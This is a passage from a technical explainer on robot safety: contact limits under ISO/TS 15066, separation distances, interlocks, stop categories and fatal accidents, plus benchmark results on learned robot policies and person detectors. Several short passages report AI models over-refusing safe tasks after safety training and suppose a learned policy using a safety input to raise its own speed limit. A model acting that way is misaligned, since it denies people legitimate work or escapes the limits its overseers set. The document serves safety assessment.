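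*ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) notes that a fast impact that clamps the hand fits neither of the specification's contact categories. The hand cannot recoil as it would in a free impact, but the contact is too short to count as quasi-static. The paper compares four ways of assessing such an impact, and 0.67 metres per second is too fast under three of them. One assumes that the hand cannot recoil. Another, from Fraunhofer IFF (2019), takes the specification to prohibit fast clamping impacts altogether. The third, from DGUV, allows a brief initial peak up to the free-impact limit, which is 280 newtons for the hand. A vendor should therefore state which assumption its speed limit is based on.

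The estimate of the robot's effective mass can also be wrong. Zanella and colleagues report that it is often too high, which errs on the side of caution, but in some postures it is too low, and the calculated speed is then too high. For a small arm without a tool, they calculate that a robot that cannot detect which body part it might hit, or whether it might trap that part, has to slow down to about 0.10 metres per second. If it could reliably determine that it would at worst bump into someone's torso or arm, it could move more than ten times as fast. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to rely on sensors, so it matters how often those sensors fail.

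A humanoid robot would have difficulty staying within these limits while walking. If the whole body of the example humanoid counts as moving mass, its effective mass with an 11 kg box is 43.5 kg and its maximum speed for a chest impact is 0.39 metres per second. The robot walks at 1.4 metres per second, and the predicted force at that speed is about 1,000 newtons, more than three times the limit. This figure is rough because the mass estimate is meant for industrial robots, not walking machines, but a vendor would need good evidence to show that a collision at walking pace stays within the limits.

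### What happens when a humanoid falls

If the example robot ends up flat on the floor, its centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres instead of the 0.8 assumed earlier, and the energy released rises from 510 to about 570 joules. That is more than 350 times the chest limit of 1.6 joules. A 65 kg mass releases 1.6 joules when it drops 2.5 millimetres.

If only 1% of the energy went into compressing someone's chest, it would still be more than three times the permitted amount. This would not necessarily cause a serious injury, because the limit is meant to prevent even minor ones. A lighter robot reduces the problem but does not remove it, since a robot as light as the 30 kg NEO would still release about 265 joules in the same drop.

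Safety claims about light arms do not apply to humanoids. An arm bolted to a table cannot topple, so limiting its speed and force also limits the harm it can do in a collision. A humanoid whose arms have the same limits can still fall on someone. A vendor that reports compliance with ISO/TS 15066 may have measured only the arms, so the buyer should ask which kinds of contact the tests covered.

Makers of humanoids have acknowledged such gaps. Tech Briefs (2025) lists falls, collisions and pinching among the ways humanoids could injure people. It quotes Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility Robotics, saying there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning robots that can share a space with people without handling the same objects. The following year, Agility presented Digit 5 for such work. The robot has to detect people and react while they are still a safe distance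 away.

### Keeping a safe distance

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone gets too close. The shortest permissible distance is the protective separation distance. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* gives the specification's formula as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

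Suppose a worker and the example robot walk towards each other, the worker at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1.4. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, then slows at a constant rate and takes another second to stop without falling.

| Term | Meaning | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 m |
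| S_s | The robot's stopping distance | 1.4 × 1.0 / 2 = 0.70 m |
| C | How far a person can reach in before the sensor detects them | 0.85 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.05 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 3.85 m |

A function that stops this robot when a person comes within two metres would act too late, even if it met PL d and never failed. Two metres would be enough only if the robot could stop from walking pace in about 0.2 seconds, which seems implausible for a two-legged machine carrying a box.

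The value of C in the example is the length of an outstretched arm and comes from DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), which also shows how the required distance depends on the sensor when the robot works inside a fixed zone. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a total response time of 0.3 seconds, a sensor that detects objects 70 millimetres wide has to trigger 1.45 metres from the zone. For a sensor that detects objects 55 millimetres wide, 0.97 metres is enough, because it can detect an upper arm and only a forearm and hand can get through unnoticed.

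The reaction and stopping times have to be worst-case values. If the example robot's computer occasionally takes half a second longer to process an image, the worker and the robot come 1.5 metres closer during the delay. An average over a thousand normal stops would not show such delays.

The person's speed of 1.6 metres per second is also an assumption, based on walking. CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*, a summary of an earlier edition of the standard on positioning protective devices, notes that the standard's methods did not cover running, jumping or falling. If the worker ran at 4 metres per second, the distance in the example would grow to about 6.7 metres. Operating conditions that exclude running are reasonable for trained factory staff but would be hard to enforce in a home with children.

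Another assumption is that the robot is harmless once it has stopped. In the worst case, the example leaves 0.95 metres between the worker and the stopped robot. A humanoid as tall as an adult could still hit the worker if it toppled over, for instance after losing power. The vendor has to add how far the robot could reach in a fall to the distance, or show that it can get down safely in time.

Distance monitoring also fits some jobs better than others. Wise pointed out that mobile robots in warehouses stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid's whole purpose is to touch things. The example robot has to walk up to a conveyor and a box but stay almost four metres from the worker beside them.

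### Collaborative applications, not collaborative robots

Manufacturers have long sold light arms with rounded edges as "collaborative robots" or "cobots". Zanella and colleagues explain that under ISO 10218-2:2025, engineers can now design and validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot. They warn that the belief that cobots are inherently safe by design can lead companies to neglect other protective measures. DGUV had already cautioned in 2017 that the term "lightweight robot" does not establish any safety characteristics.

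The tool and the workpiece are part of the application, and either can make contact dangerous even if the arm itself meets its limits. Suppose an arm with a soft gripper hands out plastic cups and stays within every force and pressure limit. If someone gives it a kitchen knife, its motors, speed and performance level stay the same, but the blade concentrates the force on a tiny area. According to Fraunhofer IFF, the specification does not allow sharp contacts under power and force limiting. A metal workpiece with a sharp edge creates the same problem. A hot pan can burn someone at any speed, and force and pressure limits do not cover heat.

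Energy limits alone would not solve this. Zanella and colleagues write that a needle causes sharp pain, while a foam ball delivering the same energy causes dull pain or none. The mass of a workpiece also matters. In 2017, DGUV judged large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for power and force limiting because their inertia normally pushes force and pressure above the limits. The example robot's 11 kg box may well be unsuitable too.

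To check an application, testers measure force and pressure where contact is likely, using a fixed device with a spring that imitates the stiffness of the body part. DGUV requires them to switch off any speed or force limits that are not safety functions, or to assume the worst case. It also advises repeating the measurements after the program or parts change. A test report for one gripper and one task therefore provides little evidence about another combination.

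This is a particular problem for general-purpose humanoids. A factory arm may handle the same part for years, but a robot that follows spoken instructions changes its application whenever it picks up a new object. The vendor cannot measure every object in advance, but it can list the permitted objects and show how the robot refuses others, or limit the claim to contact with the robot's empty hands.

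### People whom the limits fit poorly

According to DGUV, the participants in the Mainz study were aged 18 to 66; 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. This is a sensible group for a factory standard, but it included no children, nobody over 66 and nobody in poor health, so the results do not show how much pressure such people can tolerate.

The impact formula does not solve the problem either. If an engineer reduced the effective mass of the chest from 40 kg to 10 kg to represent a small child, the permitted speed would rise from 0.48 to 0.69 metres per second, because a lighter body recoils more easily. The calculation would still use an adult's force limit and stiffness, so the higher speed is unjustified without data on children.

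Height also matters, because a box that would hit an adult's hip could hit a child in the face. For a robot with an effective mass of 20 kg, the maximum speed for contact with the face is a fifth of the maximum for the pelvis, even using adult values. Validating a robot for contact with adult hips is therefore not enough for use in a home or a shop.

For frail people, a fall may be more dangerous than the contact that causes it. A push within the chest limit could make an unsteady person fall and break a hip, and neither the force limit nor the pressure limit accounts for that outcome. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards pay little attention to sustained contact, which can strain joints and muscles even without a collision. A robot that helps someone out of a chair would need evidence about such contact too.

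ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots, although ISO considers its principles useful for them. The maker of a home robot can use its limits as a starting point but needs its own evidence covering the people who live with the robot.

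## Interlocks and independent safety controllers

Most robots stay within limits on speed, force and distance only because a device stops them in time. The simplest such device is an interlock, which prevents a hazardous action unless a condition holds. For example, an interlock might let an arm move only while the gate in its fence is closed. A safety controller is a separate, safety-rated computer or circuit that reads interlocks and sensors and can stop the robot whatever the robot's main software does.

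### From the gate to the brake

Suppose a worker opens the gate of a fenced cell while a robot arm is moving. The switch on the gate has two contacts, each with its own wire to the safety controller. Current flows through both while the gate is closed. Opening the gate interrupts the current, and the controller stops the arm. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so this fault stops the arm instead of leaving people unprotected. If only one contact opens, the controller treats the mismatch as a fault, stops the arm and prevents a restart until someone has repaired the switch. A laser scanner can do the same job as the switch by turning off two outputs when something enters a preset zone.

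The safety controller then acts on the drives, the electronics that supply the motors. A function called safe torque off prevents the drives from producing any turning force. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that the motor then coasts, and that the function is intended to prevent an unintended start-up, not to stop a motor. A raised arm could also sink under its own weight, so the joints need brakes. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* says that the company's arms cut the torque and apply the brakes together. Doosan advises against doing this routinely, because the brakes are meant to hold the arm still and wear if they often have to slow it down.

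As with distance monitoring, the arm has to stop before a walking worker can reach it. If stopping takes 0.5 seconds in total, the gate has to be at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach, or it needs a lock that keeps it shut until the arm is still.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. These are unrelated to the design categories in ISO 13849-1, although both are numbered. The table gives Doosan's stated failure rates for its arms and applies them to a fleet of 1,000 arms, each running 4,000 hours a year.

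| Stop category | What the robot does | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts motor power at once | 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ (PL e) | 0.11 |
| 1 | Slows down under control, then cuts power | 4.63 × 10⁻⁷ (PL d) | 1.9 |
| 2 | Slows down under control, then stands still with the power on | 4.63 × 10⁻⁷ (PL d) | 1.9 |

The category 0 stop is the most reliable of the three, probably because it needs the fewest working parts. But the arm can leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The arm might then hit something that the path avoided. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but the drives and position sensors must keep working until it has stopped. If one of Doosan's arms does not slow down as planned, the safety system cuts the power immediately, so the category 0 stop is a fallback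 for the category 1 stop.

A Category 2 stop leads to a monitored standstill, in which the motors hold the arm in place while the safety controller checks that it does not move. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the American workplace-safety agency's guidance for its inspectors, explains that any movement during the standstill triggers an immediate stop. The robot may resume work without anyone pressing a button if the system has confirmed that nobody is in the area. This saves time when a worker loads a new part every minute. But the arm still has power, so a claim that it "cannot move" also depends on a failure rate.

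### What independence requires

If the gate is open and the drives cannot produce torque, the arm stays still even if a learned policy commands full speed. A vendor can therefore support a claim about the stop without being able to predict the policy's commands. Designers who do not keep the stop independent of the control software take on a much harder problem, as the makers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine did in the 1980s when they relied on software in place of hardware interlocks.

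An independent safety controller needs its own sensors. If it gets people's positions from the main computer and that computer misses a worker, the robot will not stop, however reliable the controller's own circuits are. The robot may also lose its protection while it is moving if a surge in the motors makes the voltage drop and both computers restart. Designers of fixed arms address this with brakes that current holds open and springs close, so a loss of power stops the arm.

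The safety controller also needs its own code, so that engineers can rewrite the main software without changing the stop function. Separate code helps only if the main computer cannot change the safety settings. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* describes two sets of limits for its arms, normal and reduced, and a safety input that selects between them. An arm might use the normal limits behind a guard and the reduced limits beside a worker. A learned policy that could operate that input could raise its own speed limit while every safety function still worked as certified.

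People can also tamper with settings. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires robot manufacturers to assess security threats and, where an attack could endanger people, to provide protection, including measures against unauthorised access to hardware, software and configuration data. OSHA recommends checking the checksums of safety settings. A checksum is a short number calculated from all the settings, and it almost always changes if someone alters one of them. It can show that the settings have changed since the last inspection, but not that they were right then.

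In practice, separation is often incomplete. Boston Dynamics' warehouse robot Stretch has an onboard controller and a separate PC for fleet management. Beckhoff, which supplies the controller, explains in *Stretch from Boston Dynamics puts mobile robots at the forefront* that its technology can use standard sensor signals for both control and safety and still help a machine reach PL d. This avoids the need for special sensors, but one faulty reading could then cause errors in both systems. The vendor should be able to explain how the safety controller would detect the fault.

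### Bypassed gates

People often defeat interlocks on purpose. German insurers surveyed 839 people, mostly workplace-safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022 for DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. On average, respondents estimated that safeguards were out of action permanently on 10% of machines and temporarily, for certain tasks, on another 17.2%. Of the respondents, 45.4% reported that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as interlocked gates, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers. These figures are estimates rather than inspection results, and they cover machines in general, not robots specifically. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards.

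A performance level does not include the risk that staff bypass a safeguard. Suppose a stop function fails dangerously once per million hours, the limit for PL d, and staff test it every eight hours. Random faults then disable it for about four millionths of the time. If staff have permanently bypassed the gate switch on one robot in a thousand, bypassing causes 250 times as much unprotected time as random faults.

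Workers usually have a practical reason for defeating safeguards. In DGUV's survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance as tasks for which people most often do so. A worker can't open the gate to watch a jammed gripper move if opening it stops the gripper. Manufacturers sometimes set a bad example. In the survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat a safeguard, and some reported machines that arrived with a substitute actuator, a spare part that can make a switch register a closed gate.

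A better design gives workers a safe way to do the job. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests special operating modes and alternatives such as an enabling device. With Universal Robots' version, the arm can move only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position. It stops if a startled worker lets go of the switch or squeezes it harder. OSHA's guidance limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second in this manual mode.

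### People already inside the cage

A gate switch detects whether the gate is closed, but it can't detect whether anyone is inside the cell. In 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at an Alabama car-parts factory, entered a robot cell with three co-workers to clear a sensor fault (OSHA, *Administrative law judge affirms citations*, 2023). A machine started up, and a robot arm struck and fatally injured her.

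Nobody in the cell had followed the lockout procedure, which requires workers to isolate a machine from its energy supply and keep it from being switched on again. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers had entered cells without lockout at least five times in the preceding 15 minutes, in front of their supervisors. The company had a written procedure but did not enforce it effectively.

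A closed gate can satisfy an interlock even when someone is inside the gated area. Michigan State University describes another death, in which a transfer robot started while a worker was kneeling in front of a rack. The gate he had apparently used was closed, its interlock key was inserted, and the machine was in automatic mode. He had not put his own lock on the key.

A robot can also restart because a sensor signal returns. OSHA describes a worker who cleaned the reflector of a light beam while the system was in automatic mode. Cleaning it restored the signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires a safety-rated interlock for starting and restarting. Restarting should require a deliberate action from a place where the operator can see the whole cell, to protect anyone inside.

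A robot can also reach beyond its own cell. The production line in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2021) had six enclosed zones, and the robot in one zone placed trailer-hitch parts in the next. Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died there in 2015. Her husband alleged that a robot from another zone had entered the one where she was working and crushed her head, Courthouse News reported. On such a line, opening a gate has to stop every robot that can reach the space behind it, including those in neighbouring zones.

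Many robot accidents happen outside normal production. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 robot accidents in Korea and found that 43% occurred during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened during operation, but typically in abnormal situations, such as removing foreign material without stopping the robot properly. A vendor that tests its interlocks only during normal production therefore misses the situations in which many people get hurt.

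### What the safety controller cannot see

A scanner set at shin height can detect a worker's legs but not the head of someone leaning over a table into the robot's path. A gate switch cannot detect a part that flies out of a broken gripper. Relying on either device to protect against these hazards is an error in the choice of safety function.

A correct setting can also become wrong. Suppose an engineer sets a scanner's zone for a mobile robot that travels at 0.5 metres per second, and a colleague later raises the speed to 1.5. With the same braking force, the braking distance is nine times as long. The scanner still works and its checksum has not changed, but the robot stops too late. A separate safety function that limits speed or stopping distance could catch this mistake.

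A shared cause of failure can also defeat a safety controller that looks independent. If the main computer and the safety controller each have a camera behind the same dirty window, both may miss the same person. Two different types of sensor, such as a camera and a laser scanner, help more, but not if one loose mounting shifts them both.

### When standing still is not safe

Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall. Agility Robotics describes how it changed Digit's safety system because of this.

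Up to the third generation, Digit's only functional-safety measure was a remote emergency stop, so someone had to notice the danger and trigger it. Agility then added an external safety controller that made Digit fall when communication failed. On most machines, losing the connection to such a controller should cause a stop, because a later stop signal might not get through. But if Digit's connection failed once every 1,000 hours, a robot running 4,000 hours a year would fall four times a year from lost connections alone.

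Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot to intervene if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. The safety controller can respond only to bad decisions it can detect, such as moving too fast. The company also added the category 1 stop, which Digit can use if it loses communication. In 2025 Agility Robotics announced these features together with an emergency-stop button on the robot, another on a wireless control unit, and a protocol for sending safety signals between devices. It said the safety controller provides functions that meet PL d.

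An onboard controller removes the dependence on a radio link, but a controlled stop is harder to make independent for a two-legged robot than for an arm. Cutting an arm's power requires little more than a working switch. To sit down safely, a humanoid needs power, balance sensors, leg motors and a computer that can keep it upright throughout. Cutting the power, the fallback on Doosan's arms, would cause the fall that the controlled stop is meant to prevent. If the main computer handles balance, the stop depends on software that may have failed. If the safety controller handles it, engineers have to verify a complex balance program instead of a simple rule about a gate. A buyer should ask which computer keeps the robot upright during a stop and what happens if that computer fails.

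Agility did not think these measures were enough to guarantee the safety of people near Digit, and it kept every deployed robot behind physical barriers. In Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), Agility's Melonee Wise said suitable tasks were those within a work zone. If a barrier is strong enough and the robot cannot topple over it, it protects people outside without anyone having to predict when the robot will fall. A lock can keep the gate shut until the robot is sitting with its power off. Digit 5 relies on detecting people instead of on a barrier.

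### Interlocks compared with learned policies

To prevent collisions, engineers could train a policy to keep away from people or install an interlock that stops the robot when someone approaches. The interlock is much easier to check. Suppose its logic has seven on/off inputs: two gate contacts, two emergency-stop contacts, a reset button and two signals confirming that the motor power is off. There are 2⁷, or 128, combinations. At one minute each, an engineer can test them all in just over two hours, though the order and timing of the signals need further tests.

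A policy that receives a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Most of these images are meaningless noise, but nobody can list the ones that matter and test them all. This comparison favours the simplest interlocks. A safety controller with many zones and operating modes has more states to check, and a person detector based on a neural network, like the policy, has too many possible inputs to test.

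Interlocks and learned policies also fail differently. Engineers know that a contact can stick or a wire can break, so they can design the interlock so that many such faults stop the robot, and test for others. A learned policy can command a dangerous movement even when all the hardware works normally, so a hardware self-test would not detect the problem. If every robot in a fleet runs the same policy, an unusual scene may cause the same mistake in all of them. A wrong interlock setting can also spread through a fleet, but an inspector can read the setting and correct it.

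Retraining a policy can change its behaviour even in situations the developer did not mean to affect, so earlier tests no longer establish how the robot will behave. An independent interlock keeps the same code and settings when the policy is retrained. The evidence for the interlock therefore remains valid unless the update changes something that evidence depends on, such as the robot's top speed or the posture from which it has to stop. A vendor that updates its policy every month should enforce limits on speed and posture in the safety controller.

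An interlock can prevent a harm only if its sensors can detect the conditions that lead to it, such as an open gate, a person two metres away or a joint moving too fast. Suppose a robot in a care home hands a resident the wrong 20-gram box of tablets. Its speed, grip and distance from the resident can be exactly the same as with the right box, so neither a force limit nor a PL e stop function can distinguish the two.

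Designers can sometimes make part of an action's meaning measurable. For example, a locked drawer might open only if the barcode on the medicine box matches the resident's prescription. This would prevent some mistakes, but the robot could still give the correct box to the wrong resident, and the prescription could be out of date. The same robot might tell someone that a wet floor is dry, or leave a hot pan within a child's reach. To prevent such harms, the robot has to understand what it is doing, which a simple interlock cannot check.

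## Learned policies and learned person detection

Developers try to prevent harms such as handing over the wrong tablets by training the robot's learned policy.

### From images to movement

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by taking a network trained on images and text and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. When someone tells the example robot to put the box on the belt, the model divides the camera images and the instruction into small pieces and represents each piece as a list of numbers. It then combines the lists through many layers of arithmetic to produce a movement command. The robot carries out the command, takes new images and repeats the process.

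Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested several such models on robot arms in *HazardArena*. Each command consists of seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for its gripper. Humanoids need many more numbers per command. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) presents Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which can control an entire humanoid, including hands with 22 degrees of freedom each.

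Some robots also have a second model for planning. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes one that follows the robot's video, plans the steps of a task and passes each step to a VLA. The planning model could choose a dangerous step, and the VLA could carry out a harmless step dangerously.

The usual training method is imitation. Software compares the model's commands with the movements in a demonstration and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to reduce the average difference. Chen and colleagues point out that this teaches a model to reproduce actions but not to judge whether they are permissible.

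### Why training does not exclude bad actions

Developers can collect only a finite number of demonstrations. Suppose a worker kneels beside the belt in one task out of 20,000. If a developer records 20,000 tasks at random, there is a 37% chance that none includes a kneeling worker. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each do 100 tasks a day would encounter this about five times a day.

Even if one recording includes a kneeling worker, it hardly affects the average error that training reduces. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) warns that additional data can reinforce common cases and steer a model away from rare but real ones.

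Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, tested in simulation how more training data affects collisions. They trained a VLA on either 50 or 500 collision-free demonstrations per task. It then had to avoid unfamiliar objects held in simulated human hands. Its collision rate was 12.7% with 50 demonstrations and 10% with 500. The study's design implies about 150 runs per model, so the difference is about four collisions and could be due to chance. A conventional motion planner, given information about the scene that the VLA did not have, had no collisions.

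Changes in the surroundings also affect how often the robot collides. In a simpler task, the same VLA collided in 2.7% of runs. Rearranging the objects raised this to 6.3%, moving the camera to 4.7% and adding noise to the images to 3.3%. Changing the background scene lowered it to 2%. A network combines so many input values that changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a different movement. Developers can train on such variations, as this team did, but they cannot cover all of them.

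Training can increase risk even when it includes only safe tasks. Chen and colleagues created pairs of tasks that require similar movements, one safe and one dangerous, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They trained four VLAs only on the safe tasks. As the models got better at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a real robot arm, one model completed 46% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones, which included handing a hazardous object to a soft mannequin representing a baby.

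The researchers then added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot approaches the work area but withdraws before doing any harm. After this training, the model completed only two of 500 dangerous tasks (0.4%) and 47.4% of the safe ones. This hundredfold reduction is a good reason to train robots this way, but it does not show that the model cannot cause harm. In simulation, the same model still completed 4% of the dangerous tasks, mostly those that closely resembled safe ones.

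Chen and colleagues also tried having a second AI model check each task and block dangerous ones. On average across seven categories, the checker caught 77% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 10% of the safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the threats to property.

### Recognising danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models recognise physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, which included questions based on hospital injury reports. Two leading models scored about 90% on those questions.

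The researchers also gave models Asimov's three laws as written instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro then scored 87.6% and GPT-4 Turbo 92%, compared with 49.2% for random answers. These models are now old, but the result is relevant to Xpeng's claim that its Iron humanoid must adhere to the three laws, because it shows that a model can have the laws in its instructions and still apply them wrongly.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, presented a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, with three parts:

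- 319 text descriptions of dangerous situations, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action.
- 287 AI-generated videos, for which the model has to judge whether someone could get hurt and when a robot could last have prevented it.
- 164 images, each with a limit on what the robot can do, such as not lifting more than 20 kg. The model has to point to objects that the robot may handle.

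Three leading models identified the likely injury from text in 92.3% of cases on average, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. Two of the three models scored 27 and 40 percentage points lower on videos than on text. In the third part, models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment for preventing an injury were off by about 0.75 seconds on average. If the example robot and a worker are walking towards each other, they come 2.25 metres closer in that time.

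More recent models still make many mistakes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,632 tasks in AI-generated scenes. A model had to choose the right kind of response (for example, to proceed, refuse, ask a question or call a person), identify the risk and propose a workable next action. The table shows results for the 540 tasks that used a sequence of images. The last column gives the share of safe tasks in which the model did not simply proceed.

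| Model | Entirely correct | Accepted a harmful goal | Held back needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (7B) | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.6% | 78.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B after safety training | 24.6% | 0% | 71.9% |

Judging by the percentages, 79 of these tasks had a harmful goal. Accepting none of the 79 is an excellent result, but the true acceptance rate could still be almost 4%. The table also shows that safety training stopped the small Qwen model from accepting harmful goals, but the model then held back in most of the safe tasks. Staff who depend on such a robot would have a reason to look for ways around its safeguards, as they do with interlocks.

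A model can also recognise a risk and still fail to avoid it. In tasks that called for special precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it chose the right response and correctly identified the risk.

How often a model refuses depends on how obvious the danger is. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues found that RoboBrain 2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of those with a subtle trap. People have also circumvented trained refusals, and some of the benchmarks in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* measure how often attacks on VLAs succeed.

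In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada, it measures whether a planning model refuses to pass unsafe steps to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, calls this testing necessary but not sufficient, because it does not certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

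These error rates are far above those of rated safety functions. A robot that made one judgement an hour like those in the text part of ASIMOV-2.0, and got 7.7% of them wrong, would make 0.077 errors an hour, 77,000 times the limit for dangerous failures at PL d. This overstates the gap, because the benchmark concentrates on difficult situations and many wrong answers would hurt nobody, but even a much better model would fall far short of PL d.

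### When the safety function is learned

If a learned policy makes a mistake, a conventional safety controller may still be able to stop the robot. This protection is weaker when the controller depends on a learned model to detect people, as it does on Agility's Digit 5.

Learned detection is useful because the example robot has to walk up to boxes and stay away from people. A laser scanner detects that something is in the way but cannot reliably tell a worker's legs from a stack of boxes. Agility also has a commercial reason to use learned detection. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said in a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

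A typical learned stop function works as follows:

1. A camera takes an image.
2. A network gives parts of the image a score for how likely they are to contain a person.
3. Software compares each score with a threshold, such as 0.5, and estimates how far away the person is.
4. If the person is too close, the software sends a stop request to the safety controller.
5. The controller makes the robot stop or sit down.

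On Digit 5, the detection runs on board, on a computer from the chip company NVIDIA, according to Agility Robotics.

Engineers can rate the controller, motors and brakes with the methods of ISO 13849-1. But if the network gives a kneeling worker a score of only 0.3, the controller receives no stop request, so even a perfect stop function does not protect the worker.

A lower threshold would detect more people but also cause more false alarms. At ten images a second, even one false alarm per 100,000 images would stop the robot about every 2.8 hours. A humanoid may have to sit down and get up again each time, beside the people the stop is meant to protect.

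### How often a detector could miss someone

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the example robot can first detect an approaching worker at 6.85 metres and must do so before they are 3.85 metres apart, the protective separation distance. They approach each other at a combined three metres per second, so they cover the three metres between those distances in one second, which gives the robot ten images in which to detect the worker. Suppose also that the detector misses a person in 10% of images and that one detection is enough to stop the robot.

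If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the worker in all ten images would be

0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one encounter in ten billion. But images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same. If a pallet hides most of a kneeling worker in the first image, it probably still does in the tenth.

Suppose that in one encounter out of 1,000, conditions like these raise the miss rate to 95% per image. The chance of missing the worker throughout an average encounter is then about

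0.001 × 0.95¹⁰ = 6 × 10⁻⁴,

or six encounters in 10,000. This is six million times as many as before, although the average miss rate per image has risen only from 10% to about 10.1%. A vendor that reports only the rate per image has therefore not shown how often its robot misses a person.

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year and meet one worker an hour has four million encounters a year. It would miss a worker about once in 2,500 years if misses were independent, but about 2,400 times a year with the correlated misses. If one missed encounter in a hundred ends in a collision, as in the earlier example, the correlated misses would cause about 24 collisions a year.

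By comparison, hardware failures at the PL d limit led to 16 unprotected encounters and 0.16 collisions a year when staff tested the stop function every shift. A perfect stop function would prevent those collisions but not the other 24. The detector could miss only about four encounters in a million without adding more collisions than the hardware.

Taking more images does not solve the problem. With 20 images a second instead of ten, the fleet would still miss about 1,400 workers a year. A different type of sensor, such as a thermal camera, could help more. If it independently missed only one in 1,000 of the workers that the first detector misses, only two or three missed encounters a year would remain. But if a pallet hid the worker from both sensors in a tenth of the first detector's misses, about 240 would remain. This is the same common-cause problem that limits dual-channel hardware.

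### Standards for AI in safety functions

TR 5469 distinguishes three uses of AI:

- **AI inside a safety function.** On the example robot, this would be a network that detects people and triggers the stop.
- **Conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls.** A gate switch that stops a robot with a learned policy is an example.
- **AI in the design and development of safety functions.** An engineer might use an AI model to write code for a safety controller that itself contains no AI.

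A vendor that advertises "AI safety" should specify which of these it means. In the first case, the vendor needs evidence about the network's performance in addition to conventional evidence for the safety function. In the second, the conventional evidence can be enough.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains why this evidence is hard to provide. Engineers normally check software against a written specification, but a learned model's behaviour comes largely from its data. Such a model's behaviour is difficult to explain, and its performance is difficult to guarantee. If the model keeps learning after testing, its behaviour can move away from what the engineers tested. Mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

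TR 5469 describes methods for handling these problems, including redundancy and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits. But it is a technical report and sets no requirements for products to meet. A statement that a robot was "developed in line with TR 5469" therefore establishes less than a rating under ISO 13849-1.

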